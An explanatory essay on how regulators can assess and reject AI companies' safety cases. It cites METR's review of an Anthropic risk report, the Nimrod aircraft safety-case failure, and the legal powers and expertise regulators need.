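METR has already rejected one such argument. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the objection had some effect. But METR could not have made the company withdraw the model if the revision had also been inadequate.

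Companies can produce safety cases without properly examining the risks. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the independent adviser still approved the work. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the document as a formality. AI companies do not have decades of safe operation to rely on, but pressure to release a model could also lead them to treat safety cases as a formality.

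To reject a safety case, a regulator needs the legal power to stop training, internal use or release. It also needs a limit on acceptable risk that the company did not choose, the underlying test data, and staff who can find the weakest step in an argument. Judges should ask whether the regulator had good reason to doubt the case, because requiring proof that the model was dangerous would shift the burden of proof back to the public. If the regulator misses its deadline, the law should treat that as a refusal. Otherwise a company could win approval by sending more pages than the regulator could read in time.
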